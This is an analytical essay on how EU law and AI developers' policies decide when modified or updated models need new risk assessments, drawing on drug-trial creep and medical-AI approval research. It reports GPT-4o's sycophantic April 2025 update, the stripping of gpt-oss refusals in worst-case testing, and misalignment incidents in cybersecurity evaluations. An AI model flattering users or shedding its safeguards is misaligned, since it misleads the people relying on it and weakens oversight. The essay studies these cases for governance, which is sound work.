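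Regulating modifiers would let authorities act against the person who increased the risk. But it would also cover a very large and varied group, including individuals and start-ups, many of whom can't see enough of the base model to judge the effects of their changes. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for both original developers and modifiers, and some binding duties for original developers. They would regulate modifiers only where modifiers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

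Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a second test, called consequence scanning. The modifier would consider who might be affected and how, and would become a provider if this revealed a major new risk, however little computing the change required. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally pass, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might not, even though that involves no training. For substantial changes, they propose a risk evaluation proportionate to the change instead of the full duties of a provider.

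This is a clear improvement for modifications whose danger is visible in advance, such as the 4chan chatbot. It would work less well for the dangers that researchers discovered by accident. A company about to train a model on number lists, or on ordinary instructions, would probably foresee no danger. Finding these dangers requires testing, and Hacker and Holweg accept that rigorously testing every small fine-tune would be a heavy burden on modifiers.

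That burden is the main argument for the Commission's high threshold. Most fine-tuning is harmless, and a duty to evaluate every modified model would cost small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones. Some would give up, which would strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. Others would ignore the law because regulators couldn't check so many of them. A threshold based on computing power also lets a company know before it starts whether it will become a provider. Williams and colleagues found verified examples of concrete harm from modifications "surprisingly scarce", though they note that it's difficult to prove a modification caused a particular harm.

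These are good reasons not to give every modifier the full duties of a provider, but weaker reasons to ask nothing of modifiers below the threshold. The original developer could publish a short set of safety tests for modifiers to run before and after fine-tuning. The tests would probably cost little and would have caught the loss of safeguards that Qi and colleagues measured, though they would not have caught a dormant flaw.

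Companies below the threshold can still be liable if their models cause harm. EU countries have until December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software. Under it, a company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer, but isn't liable for defects in the parts it didn't alter. Altered and unaltered parts are difficult to separate in a neural network, where fine-tuning can change every weight slightly. Hacker and Holweg would treat a company as a manufacturer whenever its modification made it a provider under the AI Act. Under their approach, a dispute about the one-third rule could also affect who pays damages.

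The directive covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data, and makes it easier for victims to prove their case when machine learning is involved. But if a fine-tuned model generates a false claim that someone committed a crime, that person would have to rely on national law. They would usually have to prove that one of the companies was at fault, probably without access to either model.

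## How do AI developers decide what to retest when they update a model?

When a developer updates its own model, EU law generally treats the result as the same model. The developer must keep its risk assessment up to date, but it repeats the full assessment only if it thinks the update matters enough. AI companies' own policies are similar. Most of these rules focus on whether a model has become more capable, which is a poor guide to some changes in behaviour, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

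The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models has the most detailed public rules. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers models with systemic risk.

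### When the Code requires a new assessment

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that releases such a model must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report describes the model and its test results, explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

Measure 7.6 of the chapter requires the developer to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The examples include:

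- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's abilities, its tendencies or the tools it can use have changed materially, for example through further training.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Better test methods or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

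The last example is important for inherited risk, because it can require a new assessment of a model that nobody has changed.

An update to the report requires a full risk assessment. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable in absolute terms, using criteria it set beforehand. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. If the developer changed the model deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

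The developer does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". Otherwise, frequent updates would be difficult, since the Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. But a mistake in the first round of tests can carry over into the second, as it can with new conformity assessments under the AI Act.

The developer's most capable models also need an updated report every six months, whether or not anything has undermined the explanation. There are three exceptions:

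- The model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

This cycle applies to the most capable models, so it no longer applies to an older model once the developer has released enough better ones. After that, the developer needs to update the older model's report only if it has grounds to doubt the report, even if millions of people still use the model.

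The developer runs lighter tests, often automated, to check whether an update has materially changed the model. It chooses when to run them, which could depend on how much time has passed, how much further training the model has had, or who can use it. If these tests miss a change in behaviour, the developer may see no reason for a full assessment.

### The "similarly safe or safer" test

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a developer do less work on a model that resembles one already considered safe. The earlier model is the safe reference model, and the comparison is an incremental test, which the developer applies separately to each systemic risk. The new model must meet all of these conditions:

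1. After identifying the systemic risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks, both for general abilities and for those relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard a negligible margin of error, and also small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
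3. There are no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

Suppose a developer makes a smaller, cheaper version of a model that it has fully assessed. With invented scores, the comparison might look like this:

| Benchmark | Reference model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
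| General abilities | 71 | 64 |
| Cyberattacks | 45 | 38 |
| Biology | 40 | 41 |

The smaller model qualifies on cyberattack risk if it meets the other conditions. It qualifies on biological weapons risk only if the extra point is within the margin of error or makes no material difference to that risk. The developer could therefore need external evaluators for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

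The margin of error matters more than this example suggests. If a benchmark has 500 independent questions and both models answer about half of them correctly, the standard error of the difference between their scores is:

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

Even if the two models get identical scores, the new one could be about six points better. To show with 95% confidence that it is at most two points better, the developer would need about 3,400 questions, though comparing the models' answers question by question would usually reduce that number. As under the "no detected harm" rule, a developer could benefit from testing less. The Code discourages this by requiring "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, which moves the test closer to non-inferiority. It doesn't specify how wide the margin must be.

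The third condition is harder to check. It covers changes that ability benchmarks can miss, such as the loss of safeguards that Qi and colleagues found, but only if the developer knows of them or has other reasonable grounds to suspect them. A developer that hardly tests its model's tendencies will know of few such changes. The safety margin applies here too, so a developer's ignorance should count against the exemption, although it's difficult to set a margin for changes that nobody has measured.

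A model that passes spares its developer several duties:

- arranging for independent external evaluators to test the model for that risk
- giving outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards
- updating the Model Report every six months, if the model passes for every identified risk
- publishing a summary of the Model Report

The developer must still identify the model's risks, report serious incidents and explain in the Model Report why the model qualifies.

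External evaluation is the most significant of these exemptions. Outsiders may try things the developer's team did not think of, so they can find flaws that both models share. A comparison of benchmark scores is unlikely to reveal such flaws, because it measures differences between the models.

### Which models can serve as the reference?

Normally, a reference model must have completed the Code's full assessment, its developer must have judged its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. But a model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without meeting any of these conditions. The Code's chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at that time, so each could be a reference model.

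Whether the reference model is old or new, the developer must know enough about it, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models, but about a competitor's model only if it has all the necessary information, including the model's parameters. An old model is therefore acceptable unless there is evidence that it is dangerous, while a newer one must first be assessed. Huber criticised safety law for the same difference in the burden of proof.

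The exception for old models was practical at first, because no model could have completed the Code's assessment on the day of publication, and developers would have had nothing to compare their next small updates with. That reason has weakened as developers have assessed newer models, but the exception has no end date. A company that withdraws an old model before the AI Act's August 2027 deadline for bringing such models into compliance might never assess it under the Code, yet could apparently keep using it as a reference.

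The exception is of little use for the most powerful new models, because they score well above those of mid-2025. It could still matter for small, cheap models that have caught up with the best mid-2025 models, and a great many people may use these smaller models.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it skipped. The exempted model can apparently stay on the market in the meantime. This seems generous if the reference turned out to be dangerous, because a similar model may well have the same problem. But evidence of that danger would probably also undermine the developer's explanation for the exempted model. The developer would then have to update that model's report within a reasonable time, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

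Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, exempts model B because B resembles A, and then wants to exempt model C because C resembles B. If the Code allowed this, each model could be slightly riskier than the one before, and external evaluators would never have to test B, C or their successors.

The Code doesn't mention such chains, but its wording probably prevents them. Unless B dates from before July 2025, it can be a reference only if it has completed the full assessment. The six-month rule calls the work a developer skips "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that B has not completed it. The developer would therefore have to compare C with A, so small increases couldn't build up from one model to the next.

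A developer could argue instead that B can be a reference. The Code requires external evaluation "unless" a model is similarly safe, so B has arguably done everything the full assessment required. That argument fits less well with the six-month rule and with the Code's instruction to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Neither reading is explicit in the text, however, so it would be safer to state that an exempted model can't be a reference.

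### What three developers count as a significant change

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are the companies' own published rules. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and the entry below refers to the September 2025 version.

| Developer | What calls for a new assessment | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The public release of a significantly more capable model | All models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed |
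| OpenAI | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds | The model as last assessed |
| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Less clearly defined |

The last column matters because a series of small changes can go unassessed if the developer compares each new model with the last release instead of the last model it assessed.

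Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger for comprehensive assessments. In October 2024 it set the trigger at a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements after pre-training. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with how efficiently a developer uses it, so doubling both raises it fourfold. Two successive updates that each doubled effective compute would also reach the trigger, if the company measured from the last assessed model rather than from the first update.

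Anthropic's time limit between evaluations was previously three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it completed one round three days late, which allowed its teams to improve their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. It extended the interval partly to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. A longer interval gives testers more time but also lets more changes accumulate between assessments.

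The current policy, from July 2026, has no such number. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic must analyse a model separately if it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks the company has already publicly analysed. If a model it uses internally significantly increases certain risks, Anthropic has 30 days to produce an analysis.

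Anthropic compares a new model with all the models it has already analysed, which gives it a more stable baseline than comparing with only the last release. But the earlier analysis can be in a system card, the capabilities and safety document that Anthropic publishes with a new model. When each release comes with its own analysis, the baseline moves forward almost every time. This is reasonable if each system card examines the risks afresh, but less so if it mainly describes what has changed since the previous one.

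The Risk Reports provide a check on this because Anthropic must include an estimate of the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic has also committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

OpenAI's framework follows Measure 7.6 closely, but some of its wording is looser. The Code requires an updated report on the most capable models every six months unless an exception applies, while OpenAI undertakes to "determine whether to update" its report. The Code's first exception applies only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI's version applies if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed" and leaves out tendencies and tools, so it could cover a model that had become more deceptive without becoming more capable. However,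 OpenAI has signed the Code, so its own summary doesn't release it from the stricter wording.

OpenAI also describes lighter tests that it "may from time to time" run when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. In the Code, such tests are part of an assessment that continues throughout a model's life.

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the assessment for later versions that meet the condition in the table, until it retires the model or releases a more capable one. Its first framework, from 2024, aimed for a new evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have therefore replaced numerical thresholds, which outsiders could in principle check, with wording that the companies interpret themselves. The numerical thresholds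 were also flawed, because compute is as poor a guide to danger here as it is in the Commission's one-third rule for downstream modifiers.

### Old conclusions and new tests

Anthropic's recent system cards combine repeated tests with conclusions from earlier models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers an upgrade to Claude Opus 5. In it, Anthropic states that its overall assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) "remains" low. Anthropic set out that assessment in its August Risk Report, which came out before Opus 5.5.

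A conclusion about earlier models can be good evidence about a similar new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the models it covers, based partly on experience with prior models and partly on an assessment of the covered models' behaviour and an analysis of how Anthropic trained them. The report acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with smaller models a poor guide.

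Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on capabilities relevant to cyberattacks and biological weapons and compared the results with those of other models, including Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the system card. In biology, it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below Anthropic's threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. Anthropic therefore placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold too.

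Repeating the tests also revealed both improvements and regressions. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled questions about biological weapons better than Opus 5, but it did worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without its extra production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. If Anthropic had carried over the results for Opus 5 because the two models were similar, it would have missed these regressions.

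An estimate of risk can also rise without any change to the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) raised the estimated risk of catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed this to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents were, in effect, evidence that existing models were riskier than Anthropic had thought, so a comparison of the new model with its predecessor might have shown no increase.

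The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews Anthropic's system cards in detail, is sceptical of how the company moves from one model to the next. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a familiar pattern in which the new model is moderately more capable, the scores go up, and Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce what participants had done with Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

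Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher biological threshold, noting that no participant's report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But he wanted to know what result would have counted as crossing it, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. If a company doesn't set a limit beforehand, it may judge each result mainly by its difference from the last one rather than against an absolute standard.

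### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, is the best-documented case of a model that passed its review but still had to be withdrawn. OpenAI explained what happened in public statements on 29 April and 2 May.

Since GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, it started from a pre-trained model, trained it on examples of good answers, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score, or reward, for each answer it produces. The rewards came from several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe or popular with users, and OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give each one.

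OpenAI's April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

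As with the Therac-25, the danger grew because the developer weakened a safeguard that had kept an existing flaw under control.

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks:

- Automated evaluations of areas such as mathematics, programming and general helpfulness looked good.
- The company tested for direct harms, such as dangerous answers to questions about suicide or health.
- In a small trial that compared the new version with the old one, the people who used the new version seemed to like it.
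- Experienced staff talked to the model before launch, and some thought that its behaviour felt slightly off.

The concerns of OpenAI's staff were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company had to weigh good metrics against the staff's vague impression, and it released the update because users in the trial had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

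The trial was particularly unsuited to finding this problem. People may enjoy flattery and rate it highly, so the measure of success rewarded the fault. A larger trial would have given the same misleading result with more precision.

OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), wouldn't have helped much either. The company had revised it ten days before the launch was complete, and it concentrated on three areas of capability that could cause severe harm, among them biology and chemistry. The update could harm someone who asked GPT-4o about their medication without making the model any more capable in these areas.

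The launch began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that the model praised poor ideas and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's written instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

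It helped that OpenAI had kept the earlier version of GPT-4o and could return to it quickly. The rollback gave users a version that OpenAI considered more balanced, but it didn't remove whatever sycophancy that version already had.

OpenAI said it would change its review to formally treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and let some users volunteer to try updates early. OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it also promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

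The new sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of this failure, but the rule on qualitative concerns is more useful against problems that nobody has identified yet. That rule is also harder to enforce, because testers will sometimes feel that a good model is slightly off, and a company that wants to release it will still have to decide whether to listen to them.

The EU's Code did not exist in April 2025, and it is unclear how it would have applied to OpenAI's update. Its examples of possible systemic risks include harmful manipulation and risks to public mental health, but flattery might not have been serious enough to count. If OpenAI had compared the update with the previous version under the "similarly safe" test, their scores on capability benchmarks would probably have been close. The result would then have depended on whether a few testers' unease amounted to a known difference in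 the model's tendencies.

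## Can changes that each pass review add up to an unacceptable risk?

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably worse in one step, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. A model can also deteriorate through a series of updates, each only slightly worse than the last, so no single update gives a reviewer much reason to object. Statisticians first described this problem, called creep, in trials of new drugs.

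### Drugs that are not much worse than the last one

When an effective drug already exists for a serious disease, researchers often can't ethically give trial patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the existing one. The new drug may be safer, cheaper or easier to take, so it can be worth having even if it works slightly less well. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers therefore need to show only that any loss of effectiveness is smaller than a margin they set in advance.

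D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, describe how successive trials could lead to the approval of drugs that are no better than a placebo. A slightly inferior drug passes and becomes the comparator in the next trial, where another slightly inferior drug passes, and so on. Suppose the first antibiotic for an infection cures 80% of patients, 40% recover on a placebo, and each new drug may be up to 10 percentage points worse than its comparator. If every new drug is 10 points worse than the last, the fourth new drug is no better than a placebo.

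The same arithmetic applies to any incremental test. Let R(0) be the original risk and R(n) the risk after n changes. If each change may add up to m to the risk of the version before it, then adding up all the steps gives:

R(n) − R(0) ≤ n × m

If reviewers compare each version with the previous one and allow the risk to rise by up to 2 points, ten changes could raise it by 20 points. Comparing every version with the original instead would limit the total increase to 2 points.

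The limit of n × m is a worst case. At the usual significance level, a drug that is worse by exactly the margin has only about a 2.5% chance of passing a non-inferiority trial, and four such drugs in a row would pass about once in 2.5 million attempts. Smaller losses are much more likely to pass, and so are larger ones if the reviewer blocks a change only when a test proves harm.

Sometimes the margin is a share of the existing drug's benefit. If each new drug must keep at least half the benefit of the last, the third new drug may have as little as an eighth of the original benefit (0.5³). It would still beat a placebo, but perhaps not by enough to matter to a patient.

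Researchers could choose a smaller margin, but this makes trials much larger. In an example from D'Agostino and colleagues, reducing the margin from 15 points to 10 raises the number of patients needed from about 400 to about 900. They recommend comparing each new drug with the best existing one.

There is little evidence that creep has happened with real drugs. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined 18 drugs that the FDA had approved mainly on the basis of non-inferiority trials, and found no sign of it. FDA officials explained that later trials would most likely use the original comparator again unless the newer drug had proved superior. However, GAO points out that trials without a placebo group can't directly measure how much effectiveness has declined along a chain of drugs.

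*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) used simulations to find out when creep would occur. Each simulated history began with a drug that worked better than a placebo and continued with ten trials of new drugs. To be approved, a new drug had to keep at least half the benefit of the approved drug that seemed most effective. The researchers ran 1,000 histories for each scenario and counted those in which a practically useless drug was approved.

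If each drug worked equally well in every trial, this happened in at most 6% of histories in any scenario, and in under 1% in most scenarios. The rate reached 16% when the share of patients who could benefit from this type of drug fell steadily from one trial to the next. In one scenario with such a decline, no useless drugs passed when the new drugs were on average slightly worse than the first drug, but the rate rose to 23% when they were on average slightly worse than the current standard.

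That last scenario is the most worrying for AI. A company usually develops a new drug separately from its competitors' drugs, but a developer may build each version of a model from the one before, so any loss carries over to the next version.

### Ten small losses

Suppose a model looks for a disease in medical scans. It detects 90% of the patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of those who don't (its specificity). The developer releases ten updates, each of which lowers sensitivity by 2 points and raises specificity by half a point. The last two rows show the results for 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have the disease.

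| | Original | After 1 update | After 3 updates | After 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 88% | 84% | 70% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 85% |
| Missed patients | 100 | 120 | 160 | 300 |
| False alarms | 1,800 | 1,755 | 1,665 | 1,350 |

With a margin of 5 points, all ten updates pass if the reviewer compares each with the version before it, but the third fails if the reviewer compares it with the original, because sensitivity has by then fallen by 6 points.

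Some hospitals might accept 200 more missed patients in return for 450 fewer false alarms, but nobody made that decision. At each update, the reviewer considered only 20 more missed patients and 45 fewer false alarms.

### Which earlier model should an update be compared with?

In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers update medical AI under procedures it had approved in advance, an idea that led to today's change control plans. The proposal didn't specify how to test the updates. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) compared several possible policies, including some designed to prevent creep.

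They began by defining an acceptable update. Let ε be the largest tolerated drop on a measure such as sensitivity. A new model is an acceptable update to an old one if it meets both of these conditions:

- On every measure, new score ≥ old score − ε.
- On at least one measure, new score > old score.

The second condition is meant to exclude updates that improve nothing, since companies have sometimes changed products mainly to protect their sales. But it doesn't prevent creep. With ε at 5 points, suppose one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, and the next gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 points of specificity. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after both, the model is 1.25 points worse on each measure.

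Feng and colleagues tested two simple policies. The Baseline policy approves an update if a statistical test shows that it is acceptable compared with the first approved model. The Reset policy makes the same comparison with the model currently in use. Both allow a 5% chance of error in each test.

The researchers simulated a manufacturer that kept proposing updates like the pair above, each 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. A company could do this without bad intent, for example by simplifying its model or relying on cheaper measurements. The researchers ran the simulation 50 times, each with 200 rounds and new patient data in every round.

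In another simulation of 100 rounds, the proposed models improved for the first 15 rounds, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The table gives the average sensitivity of the model in use at the end. Specificity was almost the same.

| Policy | Steady decline | Alternating quality |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Baseline (compare with the first model) | 77.9% | 74.9% |
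| Reset (compare with the current model) | 71.5% | 80.1% |

In the first simulation, the model lost about 7 points on both measures under the Reset policy, after an average of about nine approved updates. It did not lose much more than 1 point under any of the other updating policies tested.

The Baseline policy was the weaker of the two in the second simulation. Once the model had improved, the manufacturer could replace it with a much worse one that was still acceptable compared with the weak original. For example, if updates had raised sensitivity from 70% to 85%, the policy could approve a new model with 66% sensitivity, provided its specificity was higher than the original's.

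Comparing each update with the original device, as in the FDA's example of intensive-care software, prevents a long decline but may not protect improvements made since the original. If each medical device in a chain is instead cleared by comparison with the one before it, there is a risk that small declines will add up.

### Limiting bad approvals

Comparing a new model with every model approved so far avoids both problems. Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new model is an unacceptable update to even one of those earlier models. This definition covers both a slow drift away from the first model and a sudden loss of later gains.

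Repeated testing can also produce bad approvals by luck. If a manufacturer proposes 20 unacceptable models and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The researchers therefore defined two error rates that a regulator could limit over a chosen number of recent rounds, 15 in their simulations. The simpler is the expected number of bad approvals in that period. They limited it to 0.2, or an average of at most one bad approval in every five such periods.

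The policy stays under the limit by treating it as a budget. Testing each model the manufacturer proposes uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test is no longer among the recent rounds. If the budget were spread evenly over 15 proposals, each would have to pass with about a 1.3% chance of error instead of 5%. The policy compares each proposed model with the approved ones, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure, so a model has to pass every comparison.

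A fixed limit on the expected number of bad approvals can be too strict for a manufacturer whose models are improving quickly. An alternative error rate divides that number by one plus the expected number of new "benchmarks". A benchmark is an approved model that has proved better than the previous benchmark, with no margin for being worse. A manufacturer that keeps proving real improvements is therefore allowed more bad approvals.

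If the researchers had divided by the number of approvals instead, a company could have inflated that number by switching back and forth between two similar models. They also limit the expected number of bad benchmarks in the same way, to stop companies from benefiting from false benchmarks.

Both policies worked well in the simulations above. Sensitivity ended at about 78% in the steady decline and 79.9% in the alternating case, and neither policy made any bad approvals. The Baseline policy averaged up to 6.3 bad approvals per 15 rounds in the alternating case.

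The extra caution delayed some good updates. In a simulation where every proposed model was better than the current one by 4 points on both measures, all the updating policies reached a sensitivity of about 80% within 20 rounds. But average sensitivity over those rounds was about 75.5% under the two cautious policies, 77.1% under Reset and 79% if the regulator approved everything. A delay like this also harms patients, because the model in use misses people a better one would have found.

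Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies can't limit errors indefinitely without holding up many more improvements. They suggest that experts could do a comprehensive review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

Their guarantees also assume that the patients and the way doctors collect data stay the same. When the researchers let the models' relative quality change over time, the first of the cautious policies did worse than never updating, ending with a sensitivity of 63% compared with 77%. Models that were worse on average happened to look better when the policy tested them.

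### When the patients change

Hospitals acquire new scanners, change their treatments and see different patients. These changes can make a model less accurate even if nobody updates it, which affects any comparison with it. Suppose the original model detected 90% of cases when the regulator approved it but now detects only 80%. An update that detects 79% is within 5 points of the original model on today's patients, but 11 points below the performance that the regulator approved.

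Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, therefore added a limit that doesn't depend on an earlier model. The software may abstain, for example by leaving the case to a doctor. The regulator gives abstaining a fixed cost, δ, on the same scale as the model's errors. Under the proposed method, the average cost of errors and abstentions satisfies:

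average cost ≤ δ + ε

This test sets an absolute limit on average cost, so a long series of small declines in performance can't push the average above it. But the limit can be fairly loose. In the simulations, Feng set ε at 60% of δ, so the average cost could be up to 1.6 times the cost of always abstaining.

The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from always abstaining to approving everything. After each round, it multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−λ × cost), where λ controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The strategies that have worked best recently gradually gain influence. For example, if λ is 1.6 and two strategies with equal weights have average costs of 0.1 and 0.3 in a round, their new weights are about 58% and 42%.

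Feng compared this method with four fixed strategies in four simulations, two of which had changing populations. A version that chose among 12 strategies did at least as well as the best fixed strategy in each simulation. In one simulation, the population changed whenever a repeated statistical test approved a new model. Relying on that test alone worked poorly in this case, while the new method learned to abstain more.

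The method also worked fairly well on real records. One set covered over 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2009 and 2019, and the task was to predict which patients would die there. The average error of a model that was never updated rose from 0.08 to 0.10, about the same as the penalty for abstaining. The new method kept the average at around 0.08. Approving every update lowered it to 0.075, but the hospital couldn't have known in advance that this would be safe.

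The average error of a model that predicted star ratings for Yelp reviews rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars when nobody updated it. Keeping the original model is therefore not always the cautious choice.

The guarantee holds only if the population changes by a limited amount from one period to the next and someone learns the correct answer for a representative sample of cases soon after each prediction. A hospital learns fairly soon whether an intensive-care patient has died, but it could take years to find out which cancers a scanner missed. Abstaining is also useful only if the hospital still has doctors with the time and skill to take over.

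### Other companies' models as the baseline

A company can compare an update with the earlier version of the same product. It can also compare a new AI model with what other companies have already released, and count only the difference in risk as its own contribution.

This difference is called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to models that anyone can download, asking how much they add to the existing risks from closed models and older technology such as web search. If a model gives instructions for making a poison but a search engine finds the same instructions just as quickly, the model adds little risk, however alarming its answer looks. The paper concluded that the research available at the time was insufficient to measure the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse.

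OpenAI used this kind of comparison before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and the developer can't take it back. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that because of this, OpenAI gave the model's addition to existing risk more weight than in earlier releases.

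Testing only the released version would have been misleading, because attackers can remove its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues therefore acted as an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing. They trained the larger model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They also tried to make it as good as possible at hacking and at biology, using a web browser and specialist data for the biology.

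They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3:

| Area | Compared with other open-weight models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Generally the most capable, but often by a small margin | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the others |
| Hacking | Not compared | No better on any test |

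In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. In the hardest hacking exercises, which simulated attacks on a whole network, every model OpenAI tested scored zero unless it received hints.

The comparison with o3, unlike the one with open models, was a rough test of absolute risk. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. A model no more capable than o3 was therefore probably below the threshold too. OpenAI's conclusion about hacking depended entirely on this test. Only the biology results show how much gpt-oss added to what people could already download.

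OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but did not substantially advance what open models could do, which contributed to its decision to release the models. The conclusion seems reasonable, with some reservations. Wallace and colleagues did not give the competing models the same harmful training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But some of their measurements had errors of several points, and they treated test scores as the only difference that mattered. A model that is easier to run or retrain could increase misuse even if it scored the same as existing models.

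The baseline also moved while OpenAI was working. Two of the three competing models came out too late for the SecureBio tests.

### Does withholding a model prevent any harm?

The main argument for subtracting existing risk is that withholding something already available prevents little harm and may have real costs. Consider two companies with equally capable models, A and B. The following invented figures give the yearly chance of a serious attack with AI's help:

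| | B not released | B released |
|---|---|---|
| A not released | 1% | 5% |
| A released | 5% | 5.5% |

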